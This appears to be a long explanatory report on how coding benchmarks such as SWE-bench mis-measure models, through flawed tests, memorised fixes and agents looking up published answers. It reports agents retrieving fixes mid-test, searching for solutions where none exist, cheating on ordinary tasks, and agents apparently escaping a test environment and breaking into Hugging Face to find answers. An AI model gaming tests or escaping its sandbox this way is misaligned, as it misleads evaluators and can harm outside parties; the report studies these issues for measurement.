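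Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, because they checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One pull request in SymPy, the algebra project, fixed three issues with a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p). The benchmark's description covers only one of them: the function left out zero as a solution when *a* is divisible by *p*. The tests cover all three, so models often added the missing solution correctly but failed because they had not made the other two changes.

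The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model, o3, struggled with them. OpenAI found flaws in 82 of these, or 16.4% of all 500 tasks. The overall share of flawed tasks may be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. The tests for those can't be rejecting every correct patch, because o3 regularly passed them, but they may reject some correct patches or accept wrong ones.

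Models can pass many of the 82 flawed tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July 2026, whereas the highest possible score would be 83.6% if all 82 were impossible. It failed about 20 tasks, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82, and other models had passed some of them earlier. OpenAI began its investigation partly because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the project's conventions, but OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the fixes in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

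Three reviewers checked each task and still missed many flaws. Olivia Watkins, an evaluation researcher at OpenAI, explained in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that a flaw is much easier to notice when looking at a strong agent's best attempt than when considering the task in the abstract. In 2024, models failed most tasks for ordinary reasons, so their patches gave reviewers few examples of correct work that the tests had rejected.

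### Correct patches that fail

Two studies from November 2026 looked for false failures across whole benchmarks instead of only in the hardest tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models the issue and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as unfair only if both models answered no. Among tasks that earlier evidence had sorted, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks in Verified, or 23%.

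One task is to fix a Django date form that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the fixed form to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that stops the crash by returning what the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, fails the test.

The 30 best public submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks may simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests to drop the unstated requirements. They checked that the unrepaired code still failed and the reference patch still passed, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% now passed. But when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete. Some of the 61% are therefore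 probably wrong patches that passed because the tests were easier. If all of the 61% were correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required more direct proof that tests were too strict in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. Whenever a test looked too strict, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. The tests rejected such a patch in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%). Agents built on two different model families agreed about 963 of these tasks. Training with such tests teaches a model that valid solutions are mistakes.

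### Wrong patches that pass

An earlier study of false passes, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), examined 251 patches written by GPT-4 with SWE-agent that had passed all their tests in the original benchmark. Three of the researchers separately compared each patch with the reference patch. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests: 32 patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed different files or functions from those the developers had changed. Counting all 78 as failures would lower the agent's score from 12.47% to about 9%. On Verified, they judged 25 of 112 passing patches to be incorrect or incomplete, so the human review had not solved this problem.

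Comparing patches by eye is uncertain, though. A correct patch can change a different file from the reference patch. One patch that the study calls incorrect reverses only the keys of a Python dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the dictionary itself. Iterating over a dictionary in reverse produces only its keys anyway, so the two patches may well behave the same.

Running more tests gives firmer evidence. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran them on both the reference patch and the agents' patches, and reviewed by hand any case where the results differed. To resolve one issue in Seaborn, a charting library, agents had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. One agent's patch removed missing values from *x* and *y* separately and reported an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The project's own test had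 missing values in both lists, so the patch passed. It failed a new test with a value missing only from *x*.

The researchers found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests, and new tests showed that 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also found that the software that reads test results from the printed log could record the wrong test name when a test's name and result were on different lines. Correcting this changed the list of tests for 54.2% of the tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. The new tests had already caught two of these, so 169 passes became failures in total. That averages fewer than four tasks for each of the 45 agents, but it changed the rank of 11 of them. The two leaders, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

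*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively for faulty patches that pass the existing tests, and found many more. The researchers first generated tests for code near the reference patch that the existing tests never ran. They then had a language model write deliberately faulty patches, kept the ones that still passed, and generated further tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. The method also strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents scored far lower at the time, so harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests.

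Stronger tests can instead reject correct patches, especially if a model writes the tests while looking at the reference patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the *SWE-ABS* team found new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove them before the main evaluation. The team's own leading example is debatable. An issue asked Django's developers to change how the program passes a database password to another program. The reference patch also converts the password to text, and 25 agents' patches do not, so they fail if the password is set as a number. A careful reviewer might call that a bug, but the issue asked for a change in how the password is passed, and a developer could reasonably see support for numeric passwords as an unstated requirement of the kind that OpenAI's auditors objected to.

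A project's existing tests can expose some false passes. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that scores were substantially too high because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. A patch can therefore break the project's other tests and still receive full credit.

### What the two errors do together

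Correcting for false passes lowers scores and correcting for false failures raises them, so an accurate score needs both corrections. *SWE-ABS* and the study by Aggarwal and Hu each examined 30 leading submissions to Verified, so their results can be roughly combined. The table does this for an average submission, using the median gain from Aggarwal and Hu.

| Patches from an average submission | Number out of 500 |
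|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 368 |
| Passed, but failed the stronger tests | 73 |
| Failed, but passed the loosened tests | 45 |
| Correct, if both corrections are right (368 − 73 + 45) | 340 |

The corrected score is 68%, only about six points below the observed 74%. But the original tests would have accepted 73 of the 160 wrong patches and rejected 45 of the 340 correct ones, so *a* is about 46% and *b* is about 13%. With these values, the formula multiplies true gaps between agents by 0.41, so a true lead of ten points would look like a lead of about four.

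Both corrections are probably too large, for the reasons above, and the two groups of submissions may not be identical. If only half of each correction is right, the multiplier is 0.69. In either case, the average score is a fairly good estimate of how many tasks an agent solves. But differences between agents are larger than the leaderboard shows, and a lead of one or two points is weak evidence of which agent is better.

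### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and retracted

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) presented a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Many tasks involve several files and would take a professional hours or days. To avoid vague descriptions, people checked every task and added context, including a list of requirements. Only some of the tasks are public. Widely used models scored below 45% when the benchmark came out, so in February 2026 scores still had room to rise, which was no longer true of Verified.

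The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI published an audit of Pro as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Agents then explored each task's repository, ran tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and together judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro five months after making it.

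There were four main kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, descriptions that omitted requirements the tests enforced, descriptions that suggested the wrong behaviour, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. The last kind makes a task easier to pass, while the others usually make it harder. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

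A model that scores 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks must have passed some of the broken ones. The score corresponds to 587 passes, and the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes came from the 249 tasks they judged broken. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56 of 200. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, since a model can pass them with an incomplete fix, but the engineers found weak tests in only 9.4% of tasks, or about 69. By their count, at least 36 passes must therefore have come from tasks with other faults, where the model met a requirement that the description left out or contradicted. It may have inferred the requirement from nearby code, made a lucky choice, or already known the fix.

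Some of the passes behind the 80.3% score reflect weak tests, and some of the failures may be good patches. Nobody can correct the score by subtracting 30 points or adding 20 without knowing how many of the broken tasks have each problem.

In May 2026, VentureBeat reported another estimate of the error rates, from Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark. Datacurve had used a language model to judge agents' patches for 30 random Pro tasks. It said Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. This estimate raises the same difficulty, because if those rates applied to every model and task, a perfect model would score 76%, less than the best real score two months later. The sample was small, and the rates are averages over ten model set-ups. The strongest models may be much better than average at producing the particular solution that a strict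 test expects.

### The reply from SWE-bench's creators

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded on Hacker News in April 2026 to OpenAI's criticism of Verified. He agreed that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, the score of Claude Mythos Preview, but said that anyone below that level still had room to improve. He added that all benchmarks eventually become saturated and that his team was already building new kinds.

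Other participants objected that saturation was not the main complaint. OpenAI had said that the tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen the answers, and those faults would make a new benchmark unreliable long before it was saturated. Another commenter said that a model that scores 90% is clearly better than one that scores 40%, but a model that scores 93% may not be better than one that scores 90%. The formula supports this, because plausible grading errors could create a three-point gap but not a 50-point one.

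Later evidence from Pro also favours Press on the narrower point. Scale AI and Reflection AI spent 2026 repairing the benchmark, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. The two companies repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. This is a larger share than OpenAI's 30%, partly because 228 of the repairs fixed only the grading software or the environment, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests and exhausted the computer's memory. In another 119 tasks, they mostly added a requirement that the tests had enforced but the instructions had left out. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", and none of the set-ups tried on the old version had passed. After the instructions said to remove the ending, all five systems tested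 on the task solved it.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of 11 systems solves 87.2%. Dan and colleagues argue that the set is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for checking whether a change to a product has broken anything. Their results also suggest that faulty tasks caused many of the strongest models' earlier failures. However, the old and new scores are not exactly comparable, because the repaired instructions give more information and the discarded tasks no longer count.

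A company choosing between two models would benefit most from seeing their scores on only the sound tasks of a benchmark. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the verdicts or recalculate scores on the sound tasks. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

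## How models come to have the answers

Suppose a benchmark includes the nurse's issue from the time-sheet program. The project merged its fix years ago, and the corrected code is public. A model can produce that fix without working it out, either because its training data included the repository or because it finds the fix during the test. CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models, distinguished these two routes in November 2025 and pointed out that an agent can look up an answer even when the task is newer than the model. Choosing new tasks therefore protects against contamination, where the training data contains the answer, but not against look-up.

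### New questions for an old test

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, that matched the originals in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and in several model families almost every size did worse. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. On sets of this size, chance can explain a gap of two or three points but is unlikely to explain one of eight.

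The new problems might have been harder, so the researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the original problems. Models more likely to generate that text tended to lose more points on the new set, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Practice on the format can't explain the loss, because it would have helped just as much with the new problems.

Chen and colleagues wrote new problems by hand for HumanEval, but a new problem can resemble an old one. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) compared the solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, with the text that models had trained on. Models did far better on the problems whose solutions most resembled their training data than on those whose solutions resembled it least. Ganhotra puts the gap at 32 to 62.5 percentage points. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap, because problems with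 many near-copies online also tend to be easy.

### Why public repositories are exposed

Developers train models on large amounts of public code, and every copy of a project made after a fix contains that fix. A model may therefore learn the corrected version of a file even if its training data doesn't include the bug report. Release notes and forum discussions describe many of the same changes. SWE-bench added another source in 2023 by publishing each issue with its reference patch. Many of the issues are years old, so the training data for a model trained in 2025 could contain the same fix in several forms.

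In their first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues checked whether models were solving issues by reproducing a later version of the repository. They gave models the right files and compared results on tasks from before 2023 with results on later ones. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, while ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the newer ones. GPT-4 fell from 1.96% to zero, but they had tested it on only a quarter of the tasks to save money. They concluded that models were unlikely to be reproducing later versions.

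That was a fair reading of the results for models that failed over 95% of the tasks. But when scores are this low, even a real advantage on older tasks would be only a point or two. The comparison also doesn't apply to later models, whose developers could have trained them on SWE-bench itself.

### Testing what models remember

In February 2026, OpenAI tested three newer models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, reference patch and tests, and had it question each model over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the answer contained beyond what was in the question. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

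All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only the identifier of one Django task, Gemini 3 Flash gave the gist of the issue, that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and the reference patch with its line numbers. The patch replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two patterns. Nobody could work out the line numbers from an identifier, although a programmer could work out the edit from the issue.

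OpenAI found milder and much rarer signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete patch from it. Developers have still begun adding warnings to their own results. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score because laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 results that its checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

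Even a model that cannot recite a patch may remember enough to help it. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the text of an issue, without the repository or a list of its files, and asked which file contained the fault. Models named the right file in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in at most 53% of tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench. The paper also asked models to write the corrected function. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences matched the reference on SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

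These gaps suggest memory, but not necessarily of the benchmark. Someone who has worked on Django for years could also guess which file handles usernames. A model with the same familiarity would help a company that uses Django, but not one with a large private codebase.

### What recall adds to a score

Showing that a model remembers a fix does not show how much its score is inflated, because the model might have solved the task anyway. Let *r* be the share of all tasks that a model passes by using an answer it already has, and let *d* be the share of those tasks that it would have passed without the answer. Then

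inflation = r(1 − d).

If a model uses remembered fixes on 30% of tasks but could have solved 90% of those unaided, its score is 3 points too high. If it could have solved only 20% of them, its score is 24 points too high. OpenAI's questioning showed that *r* could be above zero for all three models, but it did not measure *r* or the share of remembered tasks the models could have solved unaided. A model might recite a patch under persistent questioning and still work out the fix from scratch in an ordinary test. A strong model of 2026 would probably have solved the username task without remembering the fix.

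The clearest evidence of inflation comes from tasks that a model should not be able to solve unaided, where *d* is close to zero. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these nearly impossible tasks in Verified. In one of them, Django's tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter of this name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The task's repository predated that change, so the model must have learned about it in training.

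If recall explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Some of the successes may have been good guesses, in which case recall added less here. Recall may also have helped on tasks outside this group, where a success would not have looked suspicious.

### Looking up the fix during the test

Agents sometimes search for the published fix instead of deriving one, though in 2025 they seldom succeeded. CAISI used a language model to search its records of five models on 498 tasks from Verified, then confirmed the results by hand. It found two tasks that OpenAI's o3 had solved with the help of later code, and none for the other four models. CAISI warned that its tool could have missed some cases, and it saw many more unsuccessful attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways.

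The numbers were much higher for some 2026 models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. An auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being told which had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

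Cursor then repeated the test with limited internet access and no access to later versions of the code. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. These figures allow an estimate of *d* for Opus 4.8. It retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. The true share may be higher, because the restrictions also removed some legitimate help, such as online documentation.

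Looking up answers can also change which model appears better. The table shows some of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual. Each model is shown at its highest listed effort setting, with its rank among the 18 combinations of model and setting that Jain lists.

| Model | Open environment | Restricted environment | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st to 1st |
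| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th to 18th |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10th to 11th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th to 8th |

Many neighbouring results differ by less than a point, so the exact ranks matter less than the size of the shifts. Cursor's own model lost the most places, so the company is unlikely to have designed the test to favour it. Cursor's copies of the SWE-bench tasks lacked a fix that the benchmark's maintainers had made to make answers harder to look up, so scores from newer copies may be less inflated.

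#### Attempts that cannot succeed

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, examined how often agents search for an existing fix when none is available. Eight models attempted each of 20 tasks three times, with no internet access and no copy of the solution. The tasks came from three large open-source projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. At least one model searched for the answer on 18 of the 20 tasks, and nearly every model did so at some point.

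Gui chose tasks that models solved only some of the time, and searches were more common on the harder ones, so searching is probably rarer in everyday work. On one of the 18 tasks, some of the flagged actions were also a normal part of repairing the software's installation. In another case, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that the project had published a fix, looked for it without success, and then derived its own, so a search doesn't prove that a model is unable to do the work.

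Claude Opus 4.8, a ninth model included as a baseline, almost never searched, though it retrieved many fixes in Cursor's study. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and tools, and Gui's agents could read files but not change them. Jain reports that agents tried to find the answer more often when instructed to keep working without stopping. A look-up rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, as a benchmark score does. Gui did not test OpenAI's models, which generally lost fewer points than Anthropic's newer ones in Cursor's study.

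The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, covers a wider range of behaviour. It reports how often agents cheat in any way on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report about the tracker, gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of the strongest models had the lowest rate, so greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. But these figures can't be used to correct a SWE-bench score, because they don't measure how often a model copies a published fix.

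Reusing an existing fix is often good engineering, because writing a new one wastes time when another project has already solved the problem and its licence allows copying. But every problem in a benchmark built from old pull requests has a published answer. The nurse's bug had none when she reported it, so an agent that depended on finding one could not have helped her.

### Tasks newer than the model

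Contamination is impossible if a task did not exist when the model was trained. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) therefore collects short programming problems from competition websites, records when each appeared, and scores models on problems from any range of dates. DeepSeek's coding models did markedly worse on problems from one of these websites that appeared after August 2023, which suggests that their training data included some of the earlier ones.

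Jimenez and colleagues had proposed the same defence for SWE-bench, and two projects put it into practice in 2025. *SWE-rebench*, from the computing company Nebius, regularly collects new Python tasks and marks a model's result as possibly contaminated if the tasks are older than the model's release. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* introduced SWE-bench-Live, which began with 1,319 tasks based on issues filed in 93 repositories since the start of 2024.

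In the SWE-bench-Live paper, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 19.25% of the new tasks and 43.20% of those in Verified with the same set-up. Contamination may explain some of that gap, but so may the way the tasks were chosen. SWE-bench-Live was built automatically, while Verified had gone through the human review that helped to double GPT-4o's best score. A better comparison would select older and newer tasks the same way, as LiveCodeBench does when it compares problems from one website by date.

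Tasks that are new to one spring's models may be in the training data of the next spring's models, so the organisers must keep replacing them. Scores from March and September are then based on different tasks. Small monthly sets also make scores depend more on chance, and building them faster leaves less time to find flawed tests.

Using more recent tasks does little to stop agents from looking up the answers, because these benchmarks still rely on merged pull requests. The fix is already public when the test begins, so an agent with internet access could find it.

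Another defence is to keep tasks private, as Gray Swan does, so that they stay out of training data. When a task is based on a public repository, this hides which issue the organisers chose, but the project's fix remains public. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a newer repository benchmark with unpublished tasks, makes that fix less useful because its reference solution differs from the project's own in 80% of tasks. Private tasks written by experts can offer more protection, but outsiders have less opportunity to check them.

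### Restricted environments and zeroed runs

Benchmark organisers can restrict what an agent can reach, as Cursor did. This prevents most look-up, but it also makes the test less like normal programming work, which includes reading documentation and searching for error messages. Restrictions don't stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training, so the 73.0% for Opus 4.8 may still be too high. They can also fail. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

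The alternative is to leave the internet available and penalise agents that use it to get the answer. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, which describes Artificial Analysis' combined ranking of coding agents, has had this rule since August 2026. On FrontierCode, a program checks for signs that the agent obtained the published solution. Clear cases score zero automatically, and a language model reviews doubtful ones. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a language model reviews every run that passes. Agents may still install software and read documentation.

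Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of runs that would have passed but received a zero for this or another form of cheating. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task keeps its score. A low rate may therefore mean that a model seldom looks for answers, or often looks but seldom finds them. The company warns against comparing rates across its two benchmarks because each has its own checks.

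Zeroing runs that retrieved the fix and restricting access can give very different scores for the same model. Zeroing every SWE-Bench Pro success in which Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix would have lowered its score from 87.1% to about 32%. In the restricted environment, it scored 73.0%. The 32% figure estimates how often the model passes with its own work when it is free to look for the answer, while the 73.0% figure estimates how often it can pass when it has to do the work. The 73.0% figure is more useful to a company with a private codebase, where there is usually no fix to find.

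Both defences depend on the organisers recognising a look-up. The auditing agent and the reviewing models can make mistakes, and a fix that the agent being tested has rewritten is harder to identify than an exact copy. Organisers can reduce these errors by publishing the run records, as Gui did, so that others can check the verdicts.

### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on issues and fixes that are not in the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues did this in their original paper with CodeLlama, an open model that could not follow the instructions for editing a repository and mostly returned placeholder text or unrelated code. They trained it on about 10,000 examples from other repositories, which were the ones short enough to use.

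The resulting model, SWE-Llama, resolved 91 of the benchmark's tasks when given the right files, close to Claude 2's 110, so its training carried over to unfamiliar projects. But when a keyword search chose the files, SWE-Llama's score fell from about 4% to 0.7%, a steeper drop than Claude 2's. SWE-Llama had trained on prompts that contained the relevant files, which probably left it less prepared to ignore irrelevant ones.

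Developers can now train models on many more tasks. SWE-rebench provides more than 21,000 in Python, each with a working environment in which an agent can try a fix and run the tests. Reinforcement learning on these tasks can teach a model to reproduce a fault before changing the code, or to check that the rest of the program still works. Both habits would help with the nurse's issue. But training also reinforces anything else that makes the tests pass, such as guessing the function names they use.

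Gui argues that agents learned to look for published fixes from training environments that accidentally contained the answers. That would explain why they keep searching when there is nothing to find. This remains a hypothesis, because Gui studied finished models and had no access to their training. If it is right, restricting the final test would correct the score but leave the habit in place, so developers would also have to remove the answers from the training environments.

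As with multiple-choice tests, fresh tasks can't show how much of the gain depends on the format, because the model still receives a written issue and has to pass hidden tests. Measuring that requires changing the form of the work, for example by giving the agent a vague complaint about a private program and having its maintainer judge the result.

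## What passing the tests says about usefulness to developers

A SWE-bench score measures how often a model working alone from a written issue produces code that passes a set of tests. A developer using a model writes her own request, can step in at any point, and needs a maintainer to accept the result. Researchers have measured how much each difference matters, although many of the models they tested are now more than a year old.

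### Maintainers as judges

In March 2026, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* ("PRs" are pull requests, and "main" is the official version of a project's code). They recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models' test scores on those 95 are close to their scores on the full set.

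The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 reference patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. Nobody told them where any patch came from, though they might have recognised an old fix or guessed from the style that an AI had written the code. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that a patch did not have to include new tests.

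The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though every one of them was already part of the project. They rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches on which reviewers disagree. A model should not lose points for this kind of strictness, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The average gap between the tests and the maintainers was 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together, these figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 22.7%. The adjusted acceptance rate is then

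22.7% / 0.68 = 33.4%,

which is 24.2 points below 57.6%. On these averages, 42% of the patches that passed the tests were not mergeable even after the adjustment. METR describes the share as roughly half.

The gap is too large to be due to chance in the models' results, since its standard error is 2.7 points. But METR's calculation treats the 68% as exact, even though it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

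#### Reasons for rejection

Some of the rejected patches did not properly fix the problem, and some broke other code. Both kinds are false passes, like those that stronger tests have exposed. Others worked but were poorly written, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Better tests would not catch most of these poorly written patches, because the program behaves as the issue requires. The developer still has to clean up the code before a maintainer will accept it.

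The reasons for failure differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly by writing better code. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as those two, but its code quality was substantially worse.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. The table shows that the choice of judge affects the order of the models as well as the length of their time horizons.

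| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because most tasks in Verified take people a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate. Differences of two or three minutes in the last column mean little, but the drop from one column to the other is much more reliable.

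The study offers weaker evidence that the gap grew over time, and doesn't settle the question. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

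#### One attempt and no feedback

METR's study measures how often a model's first draft is good enough to merge, which matters most to someone who hopes to accept patches without much work. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The developer of the time-sheet program, whose first patch missed the monthly summary, would also have failed if judged on that first patch.

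The reference patches in the sample were also short, changing about 17 lines on average. The same problem had already appeared with longer patches in the earlier comparison by METR (2025), where the human versions averaged more than 500 lines across 18 tasks.

#### Did the tests reject good patches?

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. Its reasons were that human reviewers had screened Verified for unfair tests, and that when maintainers looked at 31 failed patches, they found a valid one for only one of the 27 issues covered (3.7%).

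OpenAI's audit, published a few weeks earlier, makes this assumption look optimistic. It found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, many of them in tests that reject correct work. The two findings can be reconciled because an overly strict test affects a score only when a model writes a correct patch, and the models in METR's study often failed for ordinary reasons. METR's check was also small, and the patches were not a planned random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

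The average model failed the tests on 42.4% of tasks. If the maintainers would have merged 3.7% of those failing patches, the adjusted gap falls from 24 points to about 22, and if they would have merged 19%, it falls to about 12. Strict tests could therefore account for as much as half of the gap, but probably not all of it. That share could be quite different for a stronger model, because more of its remaining failures are likely to be good patches that failed a bad test.

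Subtracting METR's 24 points from Claude Opus 5's 96% on Verified would not be justified, because the newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models may write cleaner code. There is some evidence that human judges remain harder to satisfy than automated graders. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. The tasks come from one research organisation, so the results don't provide a new estimate of how many patches a maintainer would merge.

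### Requests in a developer's own words

People write issues for strangers, so a good one explains what the user did, what happened and what should have happened. The reviewers of Verified kept only the issues they considered clear enough to work from. A developer talking to a coding assistant has less reason to be thorough. She may type "night shifts come out negative, fix it" because she has the file open and expects to see the result in a few minutes.

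*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) measured the effect of this difference by studying how developers write to a popular chat-based assistant and rewriting benchmark issues in the same style. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript tasks in Multi-SWE-bench and a private set of C# tasks. The study estimated that the original issues overstated some models' abilities by more than 50% on the public benchmarks and by about 10% to 16% on the private one. For example, a model that scored 60% when its accurate score was 40% would be overstated by 50%.

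Contamination could partly explain the larger drop on public tasks, since a rewritten message gives a model less to recognise than the original wording. But the private tasks also involved a different language and different projects, so the comparison can't isolate this cause.

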